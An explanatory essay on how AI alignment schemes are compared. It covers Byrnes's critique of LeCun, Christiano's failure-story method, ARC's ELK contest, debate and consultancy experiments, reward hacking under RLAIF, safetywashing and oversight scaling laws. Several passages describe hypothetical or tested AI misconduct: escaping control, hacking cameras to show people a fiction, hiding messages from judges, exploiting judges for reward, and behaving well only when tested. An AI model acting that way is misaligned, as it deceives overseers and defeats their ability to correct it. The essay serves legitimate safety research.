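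Byrnes disagreed in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), arguing that an AI built on these suggestions would probably not care about people and would try to escape their control. If it dislikes hunger, it has a reason to take charge of its own power supply in case people refuse to recharge it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to seek control. The AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even without all three drives, a wish to design better solar cells would give it a reason to acquire resources. Treating the AI well would not be enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain but don't repay kindness unless it suits them.

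LeCun described the friendlier drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guessed how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or is in pain. Developers combine the ratings into one score, train a network to predict it, and freeze that network inside the Intrinsic Cost module. An AI could then score highly by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they thanked it.

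Byrnes thought something like this was fairly likely. The score network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the AI has tried. Both will make mistakes, and an AI searching for attractive plans will tend to find the mistakes that make bad plans look good. Developers could not simply patch the problem, because nobody knows how to make networks reliable on strange inputs selected to fool them. They could penalize unfamiliar plans, but the obvious ways of doing this would also severely limit the AI's ability to learn and invent.

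One reader pointed out that the module would receive the AI's own representation of the world instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the score network more reliable, but people would then have to label the AI's obscure internal concepts as good or bad. He also could not see how a frozen module would keep interpreting the AI's representations correctly as they changed during learning.

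#### Leventov's modifications

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is another name for LeCun's architecture. Leventov suggested, among other things, an "Altruism Controller" that would track how much the AI's plans usually depend on concern for people and how much on its own needs. For example, a robot's plan for opening a kitchen cabinet would mostly serve its own efficiency, but its plan for the whole day should mostly concern people's happiness. If the robot's own needs dominated a plan more than was normal for the situation, the controller would make it reconsider the plan.

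Leventov admitted that the controller might fail unexpectedly or the AI might tamper with it. He wrote that LeCun's architecture was not provably safe, but neither was RLHF or any other approach built on current methods. Only the approach associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aimed to prove safety, and many people doubted that such a proof made sense.

He also proposed adding components to the critic that would check whether the AI's plans showed the same discipline people have in ethics, physics, game theory and other subjects. He thought that perhaps the biggest problem was that people disagree about these subjects. In a comment, Byrnes set that problem aside by imagining that only the opinions of one woman, Alice, mattered, but he still had "no idea what code to write".

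#### What the exchange settled

Leventov's comparison is a good answer to anyone who rejects LeCun's architecture for lacking a proof but recommends RLHF instead. To see why, suppose two schemes, A and B, depend on the same tool, which works with probability s. If the tool works, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 30%, so their overall chances are 0.5s and 0.3s. A is better than B however doubtful the tool is. But suppose developers could also wait, with a 25% chance of a good outcome. A is then better than waiting only if s is greater than 0.5.

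The comparison is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because he wanted a strong reason to believe the AI would be controllable or would care about people, rather than a proof. He also thinks each way of building AGI has its own alignment problem, so two schemes that both lack a proof may be unsafe in different ways and to different degrees.

Some schemes are too vague to rank. If the chance that Leventov's extra components would work is anywhere from 0 to 60%, depending on details that nobody has supplied, they can't be ranked above or below a scheme with a 20% chance. It is fairer to leave such a scheme out of the ranking until somebody supplies the details.

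Leventov supplied many of them three weeks later. In his new version, a powerful language model repeatedly criticizes and improves plans with the help of approved textbooks, and LeCun's system learns from the results. This gave critics something definite to examine and made a large flaw obvious. The procedure needs a language-model system that is already aligned, and one reader asked why anybody who had such a system would use it to train a less transparent one. Leventov himself thought the circumstances in which the new version would be useful were rather unlikely.

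The truth-seeking adviser, Byrnes's favourite scheme of 2026, has the same weakness as Leventov's first proposal, so its technical score is little more than a guess.

### The worst-case method

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes a stricter way of looking for flaws. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. One party proposes a training algorithm. Another looks for any plausible story in which the algorithm leads to egregious misalignment or is too costly to compete with unsafe methods, and a single story is enough to reject it. If nobody can think of one, the proposer adds more detail, which makes failures easier to find. If a precise algorithm still survives, it is ready for experiments. Christiano alternates between the two roles in his own research.

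Christiano gave a simple form of human feedback as an example. An AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out each of several plans, and it chooses the plan whose predicted video people would like best. In his story, the AI understands the world better than its judges do. It finds a plan to secretly gather resources, hack the cameras and show people a pleasant fiction, and it chooses that plan because the fiction looks better than any real future. Christiano thought this failure was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and for his purposes it only had to be plausible.

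The stories also have to withstand criticism. In another proposal, *imitative generalization*, developers search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions as the AI. Christiano imagined an AI that simulated the world atom by atom and read its predictions directly off the simulated computer that stored the data, so it never needed to connect atoms with the things people care about. He then realized that this story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the same difficulty arose in a more realistic story, where the AI merely uses concepts alien to people, so he went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

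Christiano finds this method faster than experiments, because thinking of one failure is often easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. An algorithm that survives should also have a good chance of working even if AI develops unexpectedly. He guessed he had a 25 to 50% chance of finding such an algorithm. He also thought it about as likely as not that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to continue in parallel.

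The method rejects a scheme even if its flaws are fatal only under some assumptions. That makes sense for someone trying to invent an algorithm that works under all of them, but the rejected schemes may still be worth using or studying. Christiano himself had worked on RLHF despite its known flaws.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, applied the method to *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the standard example, in which an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating a complicated set of controls. Developers want the AI to tell the truth about whether a robber has taken the diamond, but the robber or the AI may have tampered with the cameras the developers use to check.

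In ARC's version, one part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the diamond. Developers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which answers using the information about the diamond in that state. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right, so examples that people can label correctly do not distinguish them. Their answers differ when a hacked camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

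In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), under rules set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. A strategy could win at least $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the "breaker", who looks for failures, would have to come up with a new one. A promising strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000.

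#### A proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the world should change its answers only slightly. A robber might steal the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames of the video, and a person watching sees nothing wrong.

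Almost nothing changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator would give nearly the same answers about both. A human simulator would report the diamond missing in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for large changes in its answers between similar situations. The simplest way to judge similarity is to check whether the predictor's internal states are close.

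In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence, but it can change the meaning from the diamond being safe to its being stolen. A direct translator would then have to give very different answers for two nearly identical internal states, and would be penalised for answering honestly. Developers might try to make the predictor represent the world more smoothly, but the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

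The counterexample shows that the proposal fails if predictors represent the world in a certain way. It leaves open whether real predictors do, so the flaw rules out the proposal only if that assumption is true.

#### How the contest ended

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. According to its report, *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No one won $50,000. The report groups the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries, by the counterexamples that break them. The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but they had already considered most of the approaches and had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. They also admitted to making many fuzzy judgments and to applying slightly different standards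 in the two halves of the contest.

The awards in effect ranked broken proposals. One popular idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help another AI with some task, on the theory that honest answers carry more useful information. But a reporter could cheat by hiding messages in its choice of words. ARC thought there would almost always be some way to do this, and gave proposals with this weakness only honourable mentions.

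Other entrants blocked the trick by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. To break these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in its answers about things nobody could check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid that topic, but ARC expected more realistic cases to remain. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because it considered the hidden messages a substantial extra assumption.

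The same approach works for comparing any schemes whose flaws are fatal only under some assumptions. A scheme is better if a critic has to assume more to break it, provided the extra assumptions are unlikely.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to use a model's internal structure to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically, even if it never does so in testing. If the plan succeeds, researchers will be able to consider the probability of a failure as well as whether it is plausible.

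### Correcting a scheme in use

LeCun regards AI safety as an engineering problem like the safety of cars and aircraft, which engineers have improved through testing, redundancy and learning from accidents. Engineers don't usually require a design to withstand every plausible failure scenario. By that standard, a scheme only has to work in the cases that are likely to come up, and developers can fix other problems as they appear.

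In the comments on *My research methodology*, a reader made a similar point about bridges. Most physically possible bridges would fall down, but a person could reliably win money by betting that real ones will not collapse on completion. The reader thought the analogy was inexact, since an alignment scheme might fail suddenly in a way nobody could fix. Someone replied that the analogy depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, which nobody can do for AGI. Another reader suggested that bridges had fallen down quite often for thousands of years, until people had seen enough of them fail to develop exact models.

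Bridge builders could learn from collapses because other people survived to build the next bridge. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that people trying to make AI more capable can likewise always recover from a failure and try again, but people trying to align it may not be able to. The commenter added that alignment researchers have to rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether they have succeeded, whereas developers can measure capability by something as simple as revenue.

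Fixing a scheme's faults as they appear in use works only if developers survive the failures that reveal them. Suppose that a scheme has ten hidden faults, each of which will cause one failure, and that developers have an independent 99% chance of surviving and fixing each failure. Their chance of getting through all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If their chance with each failure is only 90%, the total falls to about 35%. Waiting for failures and fixing them is reasonable for a chatbot that invents facts, because users can usually discover the mistake and survive it, but it is much worse for a system that behaves well until it can overpower its developers.

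### Do most schemes miss the central difficulty?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe the decisive failures will be of that unsurvivable type. Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, when an AI becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous, because a mistake at that point could kill everyone. In 2022, Soares reviewed a range of other researchers' plans and argued that most did not address the central difficulty. He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. Natural selection, for instance, favoured people who left many descendants, but people now use their intelligence for many other ends. If he is right, a scheme could pass every test on a weaker system and then fail on a more capable one.

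Christiano's post originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky replied that it was the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody could describe a way of avoiding it concretely enough for an ordinary machine learning researcher to write a skeleton of the code. Byrnes made the same demand of Leventov, but Yudkowsky applied it to the whole field.

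Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea behind it. He compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a remote server. Software may well allow this if nobody takes precautions, but he thought good programmers should be able to prevent it. Disaster is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, but he denied that this makes it the default result of people's actual attempts to build useful AI. He thought "winging it" was much more likely than Yudkowsky believed to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

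In a 2022 reply to the argument about first tries, Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can learn from experiments and failures before then. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all testing, but it doesn't refute Soares, who could agree that experiments teach something and still expect the lessons to fail when AI abilities grow quickly.

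Even if Soares is right, his objection does little to help us choose among the schemes he criticizes, because most of them share the flaw. It is mainly a reason to look for a different type of scheme or to delay building such a system.

### Who has to prove what

These disputes are partly about who bears the burden of proof. A reader of Christiano's post listed five standards for accepting a scheme:

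1. Somebody can tell a story about how it works.
2. People have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. They have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
4. They can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. They can also give an argument that the scheme will not fail, using concrete premises that each seem highly likely to be true.

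The reader expected many AI companies to be content with a story about how their scheme works, and the better ones to ask whether it was likely to fail. LeCun's engineering approach is close to the second standard. Under it, critics have to show that a failure will probably happen and that developers could not correct it in time.

Critics have to show much less under Christiano's method. He considered a story about failure "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the scheme's defender has to refute the story or change the scheme. He saw little difference between looking for plausible failures and looking for possible ones. He saw a positive argument for safety as a further step, which researchers could attempt after searching for a long time without finding any story about failure.

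The reader associated the demand for a positive argument with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. This demand puts the burden of proof on the defender from the start. A lack of objections does not meet that burden, because critics may have missed a flaw. Even an argument with likely premises can be weak. If it has five independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%.

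The burden of proof should also depend on the decision, since a scheme's defender needs to prove much less to justify studying it than to justify relying on it.

Byrnes puts the burden on AI developers and wants them to meet it early. In his critique of LeCun, he compared LeCun's architecture to a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species. If the plan gave only a few sentences to making the species care about people or stay under their control, he would want its designers to halt all other work until they had solved that problem. The problem might have no solution, or developers might work out how to build a callous AI years before anyone knew how to build a kind one.

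He did not object to LeCun proposing a flawed plan, since he often proposes flawed plans himself. He objected more to LeCun's public statements, which seemed to oppose work on the problem. Leventov agreed that the problem might be impossible to solve, but still thought that alignment researchers should study LeCun's architecture, even if nobody intended to build it, because looking for its flaws would prepare them to check the alignment proposals that AI systems will one day write.

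## Testing schemes against each other

Researchers can sometimes find out how often a scheme fails, and whether its rivals fail less often, by trying the schemes on existing AI systems. They can't learn this from a story about how the scheme could fail. However, an unfair test can easily favour the worse scheme.

To compare two alignment schemes fairly, researchers have to try both on the same model and the same task, with similar amounts of computing power. Otherwise, the scheme with the higher score may have helped less. Suppose scheme A gets a new model to respond safely to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and scheme B gets an older model to respond safely to 70% of them. If the new model already responded safely to 78% without A, and the older model to 60% without B, then A added only 2 points and B added 10.

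Comparing alignment schemes requires a simple baseline, because an elaborate scheme is hard to justify if a simple one works just as well. It also requires a measure of safety that does not rise whenever a model becomes more capable overall. Otherwise the scheme that improves the model's capabilities most will look like the safest.

Researchers cannot always arrange a direct comparison. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI systems and 28 human researchers proposed fixes for alignment failures, but Anthropic cautioned that the study did not compare the two groups directly. The study therefore can't settle whether people or AI systems propose better fixes.

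### Debate against a single adviser

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Debate is one of the few schemes researchers have repeatedly tested against another, usually *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They asked questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After a debate, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. But debate may have helped mainly because the debaters could quote the text to the judge. The result may not carry over to an AI much cleverer than its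 judge, which will have other advantages besides access to a document.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested more kinds of advantage over the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the judge could not see the text, debate also beat a judge working alone, but a judge given the text did better still. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over leaving the judge alone, and the weakest judge did better without debate.

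The rules also helped debate beat consultancy. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. When the adviser could choose, it picked the right answer to 84% of the text questions with no hidden document, so a judge who always believed it would be right on 84% of them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy with assigned answers was probably a weak method to beat. Assigned answers also matter to the result of *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often. That is a serious danger if the adviser is dishonest, but an experimenter who assigns wrong answers half the time decides in advance how often the adviser will be dishonest.

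Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the AI choose which answer to argue for. A single adviser was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges in a debate were slightly less accurate than those with a single adviser when the AI had chosen the right answer, and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. Overall accuracy was no better with debate, and was worse when judges were weaker. Debate is still preferable if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, which is plausible when the judge's verdict is used as a reward in training.

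#### A fairer adviser

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal designed the experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) with these difficulties in mind. One AI solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a second AI said whether it agreed and explained why. Neither AI had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, and the judge could see both the problem and the solution.

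They also chose a measure that does not reward gullibility. For each kind of verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", they computed

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of the actual cases that the judge identifies. They then averaged the two F1 scores. Suppose that 84 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. The judge's accuracy is 84%. Its F1 score is about 0.91 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so the average is only about 0.46.

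Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of them and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, adding a critic seems to have made the judge do less checking of its own. The share of its correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues point out, but developers could easily check both conditions before using debate.

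Debate's advantage depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. In one pairing, debate led by 14 points under the original instructions. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and the lead shrank to 7.3 points. Computing power doesn't seem to explain the remaining lead, at least on the coding problems, because a second adviser did not close the gap.

The most useful result may be that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. The experiment therefore gives little reason to run a full debate to check a single answer, since one independent critique takes less work.

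#### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) compared debate with consultancy, using people as judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known technologies. About half began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who talked to a single adviser instead (consultancy), accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

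This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. It also finished only about 8 points above chance. Taking a weighted vote of several people raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with cheaper AI judges can't assume that debate will help the AI judges as much.

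#### Debate in training

In all these experiments, researchers asked models that were already trained to play a role. But debate is meant to train models, and training gives a model many chances to learn what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF except that an AI judge supplies the reward.

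Researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the rewards it gave kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near the peak for much longer.

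Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the two methods. The staying power matters more than the 2 points, because developers with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop.

Debate won only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which impressed the judge, and it soon won almost every time whether or not the solution was right. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer prevented this but also kept it from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, and it is unclear how developers would find the right restrictions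 for those tasks.

### A simple method that won

Interpretability researchers had a similar experience with *sparse autoencoders*, one of their most popular tools. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something people can understand. A reliable dictionary would be very useful for a scheme like Byrnes's 2023 plan, which requires developers to find the concept of human flourishing inside a network.

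A *linear probe* is much simpler. Developers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit one weight to each number in the list. For a new request with internal activity x₁ to xₙ, the probe computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and flags the request if the score is above a chosen level.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The sparse autoencoders did worse. The team concluded that linear probes worked very well and took little compute. Because of this result and similar work elsewhere, it made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

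Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting misleading patterns in data and recognizing poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. In a post about this work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They also warned that an autoencoder's accuracy in rebuilding the list of numbers may be a poor measure of its usefulness. The two projects are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both.

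Another researcher concluded from results like these that earlier successes were weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than people had thought, because a simple method could have achieved the same thing. The researcher also concluded that interpretability tools seem to beat simple methods on fewer tasks than people had expected, which makes the whole field somewhat less important.

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks, as Kantamneni and colleagues accept. A probe can find only what developers already know to look for, since they have to supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder might find something that nobody had thought to label, such as a goal the developers never intended, and testing how well it detects harmful requests does not measure that. But Google DeepMind was deciding what to pursue, so it only had to conclude that its researchers could probably learn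 more from something else.

### What a winning score can hide

A perfectly run test can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how far common safety tests simply measure general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and found the single combination of scores that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They used this combination as each model's ability score, then checked how closely the models' ability rankings matched their rankings on various safety tests.

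| Test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
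| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore improve its scores on the first four tests just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse, so a good score on those tests is harder to get as a side effect of greater capability. A low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than general ability, not that the test is any good.

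The debate experiments relied heavily on these tests. Khan and colleagues used QuALITY, and the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues also used GPQA and TruthfulQA. This is a limited problem, because a correlation across different models matters less when researchers compare two schemes with the same judge and debaters. Similarly, Ren and colleagues say that one measure of how well models estimate their own uncertainty is misleading for comparing models but may work for comparing techniques on a single model.

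They have another objection, which applies even when the model is fixed. They regard much of the research on supervising stronger models as ordinary work on improving accuracy, under another name. A scheme that helps a judge reward correct mathematics will probably make the trained model better at mathematics, whether or not the model becomes more honest. Elasky and colleagues partly avoid this problem by separately reporting how often judges accept wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced that error rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, the wrong solutions were honest mistakes by models trying to get the right answer, not attempts to deceive the judge.

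#### Stronger systems

A scheme that wins with today's models could lose with later ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how success changes as the gap between overseer and AI grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for malicious code hidden in a program, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where the overseer's chance of winning is

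p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400)),

and E is a player's rating in its role. A player 400 points behind its opponent in the game wins about one time in eleven. They then worked out how skill in each role depends on general ability, which they measured by users' votes on a public website.

They applied the results to a plan in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more points where the plan can fail. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the escape.

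Debate added less than 2 points over guessing. It seems far ahead because a judge who picks a side at random wins 50% of debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates for all four games fell further with stronger opponents.

In one encouraging result, Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better in debates about questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But in the hidden-code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. If these trends continued, debate would hold up better than code inspection. However, the games were simple, and we can't tell from the models available in 2025 whether the trends would continue for far more capable systems.

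#### Models that recognize a test

The people running a test also need the model to behave as it would in real use. Nate Soares illustrated the difficulty in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Before making Bob the dictator of a country, people might make him the pretend dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse to make him the real dictator, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands an army.

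In numbers, suppose that a scheme has a 50% chance of working, that a model it has made safe passes a test 90% of the time, and that an unsafe model passes 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that the scheme worked rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

If an unsafe model can recognize the test and behave well during it, it also passes 90% of the time, and the chance that a passing model is safe stays at 50%. Comparing schemes this way could lead to the wrong choice if one of them produces models that are better at noticing tests.

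The debate experiments have barely addressed this problem. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive, and Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that their debaters had been trained for honesty, which may have made them poor liars. In the 2026 training study, the rewards overrode instructions to behave badly, and debate did better than training without a critic. This result is reassuring about models that follow bad instructions, but a model with a bad goal of its own would have a reason to hide it.

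### Judging plans that nobody can test yet

Many schemes are for systems that don't exist yet, so people have to compare written plans instead of results. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when it published its 2022 plan, thought this was less of a problem because judging an alignment proposal is easier than producing one. If so, AI systems can write proposals and people can pick out the good ones. He argued that the field would otherwise be in trouble even without AI help, because researchers who found a good proposal would struggle to convince anyone else to use it.

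The main objection is that far more proposals look right than are right. One critic illustrated this with short texts of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of the possible texts would look like promising proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would find a working proposal about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never find one. More careful review would help, but not enough. The critic guessed that five years of study by a top researcher might cut the number of convincing proposals to 2¹⁵⁰. Only one in 2⁵⁰ of those would work, which is less than one in a thousand trillion.

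The figures are invented. Another commenter pointed out that the argument proves too much, since it would also imply that people almost never write a convincing proposal that is correct. Defenders answered that people reason their way to a proposal rather than choosing at random from everything that sounds good, and that their mistakes are mostly honest. An AI might instead have learned to produce whatever reviewers approve of.

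This exchange makes the objection narrower and more believable. The risk of a bad proposal fooling a reviewer depends less on how many such proposals exist than on how the author arrived at the one being reviewed. The risk is greatest when developers train an AI on reviewers' approval, because that training favours persuasive proposals whether or not they work. It is smaller for plans by human researchers such as Byrnes, who listed the flaws in his own plan.

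The two sides also disagreed about whether recognizing a good code is easier than inventing one. One commenter thought it obviously was. A sceptic replied that cryptographers had spent most of their effort learning to recognize a good code, by discovering how attackers can break one. Designing the widely used cipher AES might have taken about a tenth as much work, and cryptographers still can't prove that it is secure. The sceptic thought alignment was harder than cryptography and more like philosophy, where people are easily convinced by arguments with hidden flaws.

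Leike thought the strongest version of his claim, that people can reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, was probably false, although it might hold for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. His more modest claim was that people judge proposals better than they produce them when they have the same AI assistance for both. The experiments on debate and critique, which are forms of such assistance, give this claim some support, since an independent critic can help a judge reject wrong answers. But researchers could measure that help only because they knew the right answers. They don't have right answers for alignment plans, so they can't measure how often an assisted reviewer approves a bad one.

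#### Institutions as judges

Even if experts can judge a plan, the people with power over AI development may not be able to. In the same 2023 post, Soares imagined that governments had halted AI progress and officials had to decide which teams could continue. He thought they might manage this if several teams had detailed, competing theories of how AI systems think. Teams could show their understanding by hand-writing small programs that do part of what a trained network does, or by predicting a system's strange failures before anyone observed them. Officials could then listen to the scientific consensus.

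Soares expected something much messier. One team would point out how rarely its AI says anything offensive, another would report that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third would promise to have AI systems report each other's misbehaviour. Officials would be virtually unable to tell which of these plans were real solutions. The best answer, that nobody understands these systems well enough to continue, might not be among the options, which would make them a bad lot in van Fraassen's sense. The teams that want to race ahead would also have money and status on their side, and officials would find it hard to keep refusing them when nobody can say exactly what is missing. Soares concluded that the world should stop and look for another route, because a pause for more alignment research would not be enough.

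A commenter thought Soares had the history of technology backwards. The Wright brothers built gliders before they had worked out in theory how to steer an aircraft. They found that much of the accepted theory was wrong, collected their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once their gliders were good enough to test it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a complete theory before any experiments. It is weaker against Soares's main worry, because an AI might deliberately behave well while its designers are watching, and a glider can't.

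Soares's suggestion about predictions is useful even to people who reject his conclusion. Officials who can't follow a theory can still ask rival teams to predict how an existing system will behave in an unfamiliar situation, and then check who was right. A team with a real understanding should win such contests more often than one that only has a persuasive document. But Soares warned that a theory can make correct predictions for a long time and still fail when it matters, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light.

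## Combining schemes that fail in different ways

Tests that rank schemes against each other matter most when developers can use only one, but developers can often combine several. For example, a company can train a model with RLHF, monitor its internal activity with a linear probe, and have a second AI criticize its answers. A scheme that lost every head-to-head test might still be worth adding, depending on how much it reduces the risk that the other schemes leave. It reduces that risk very little if it usually fails when the others do.

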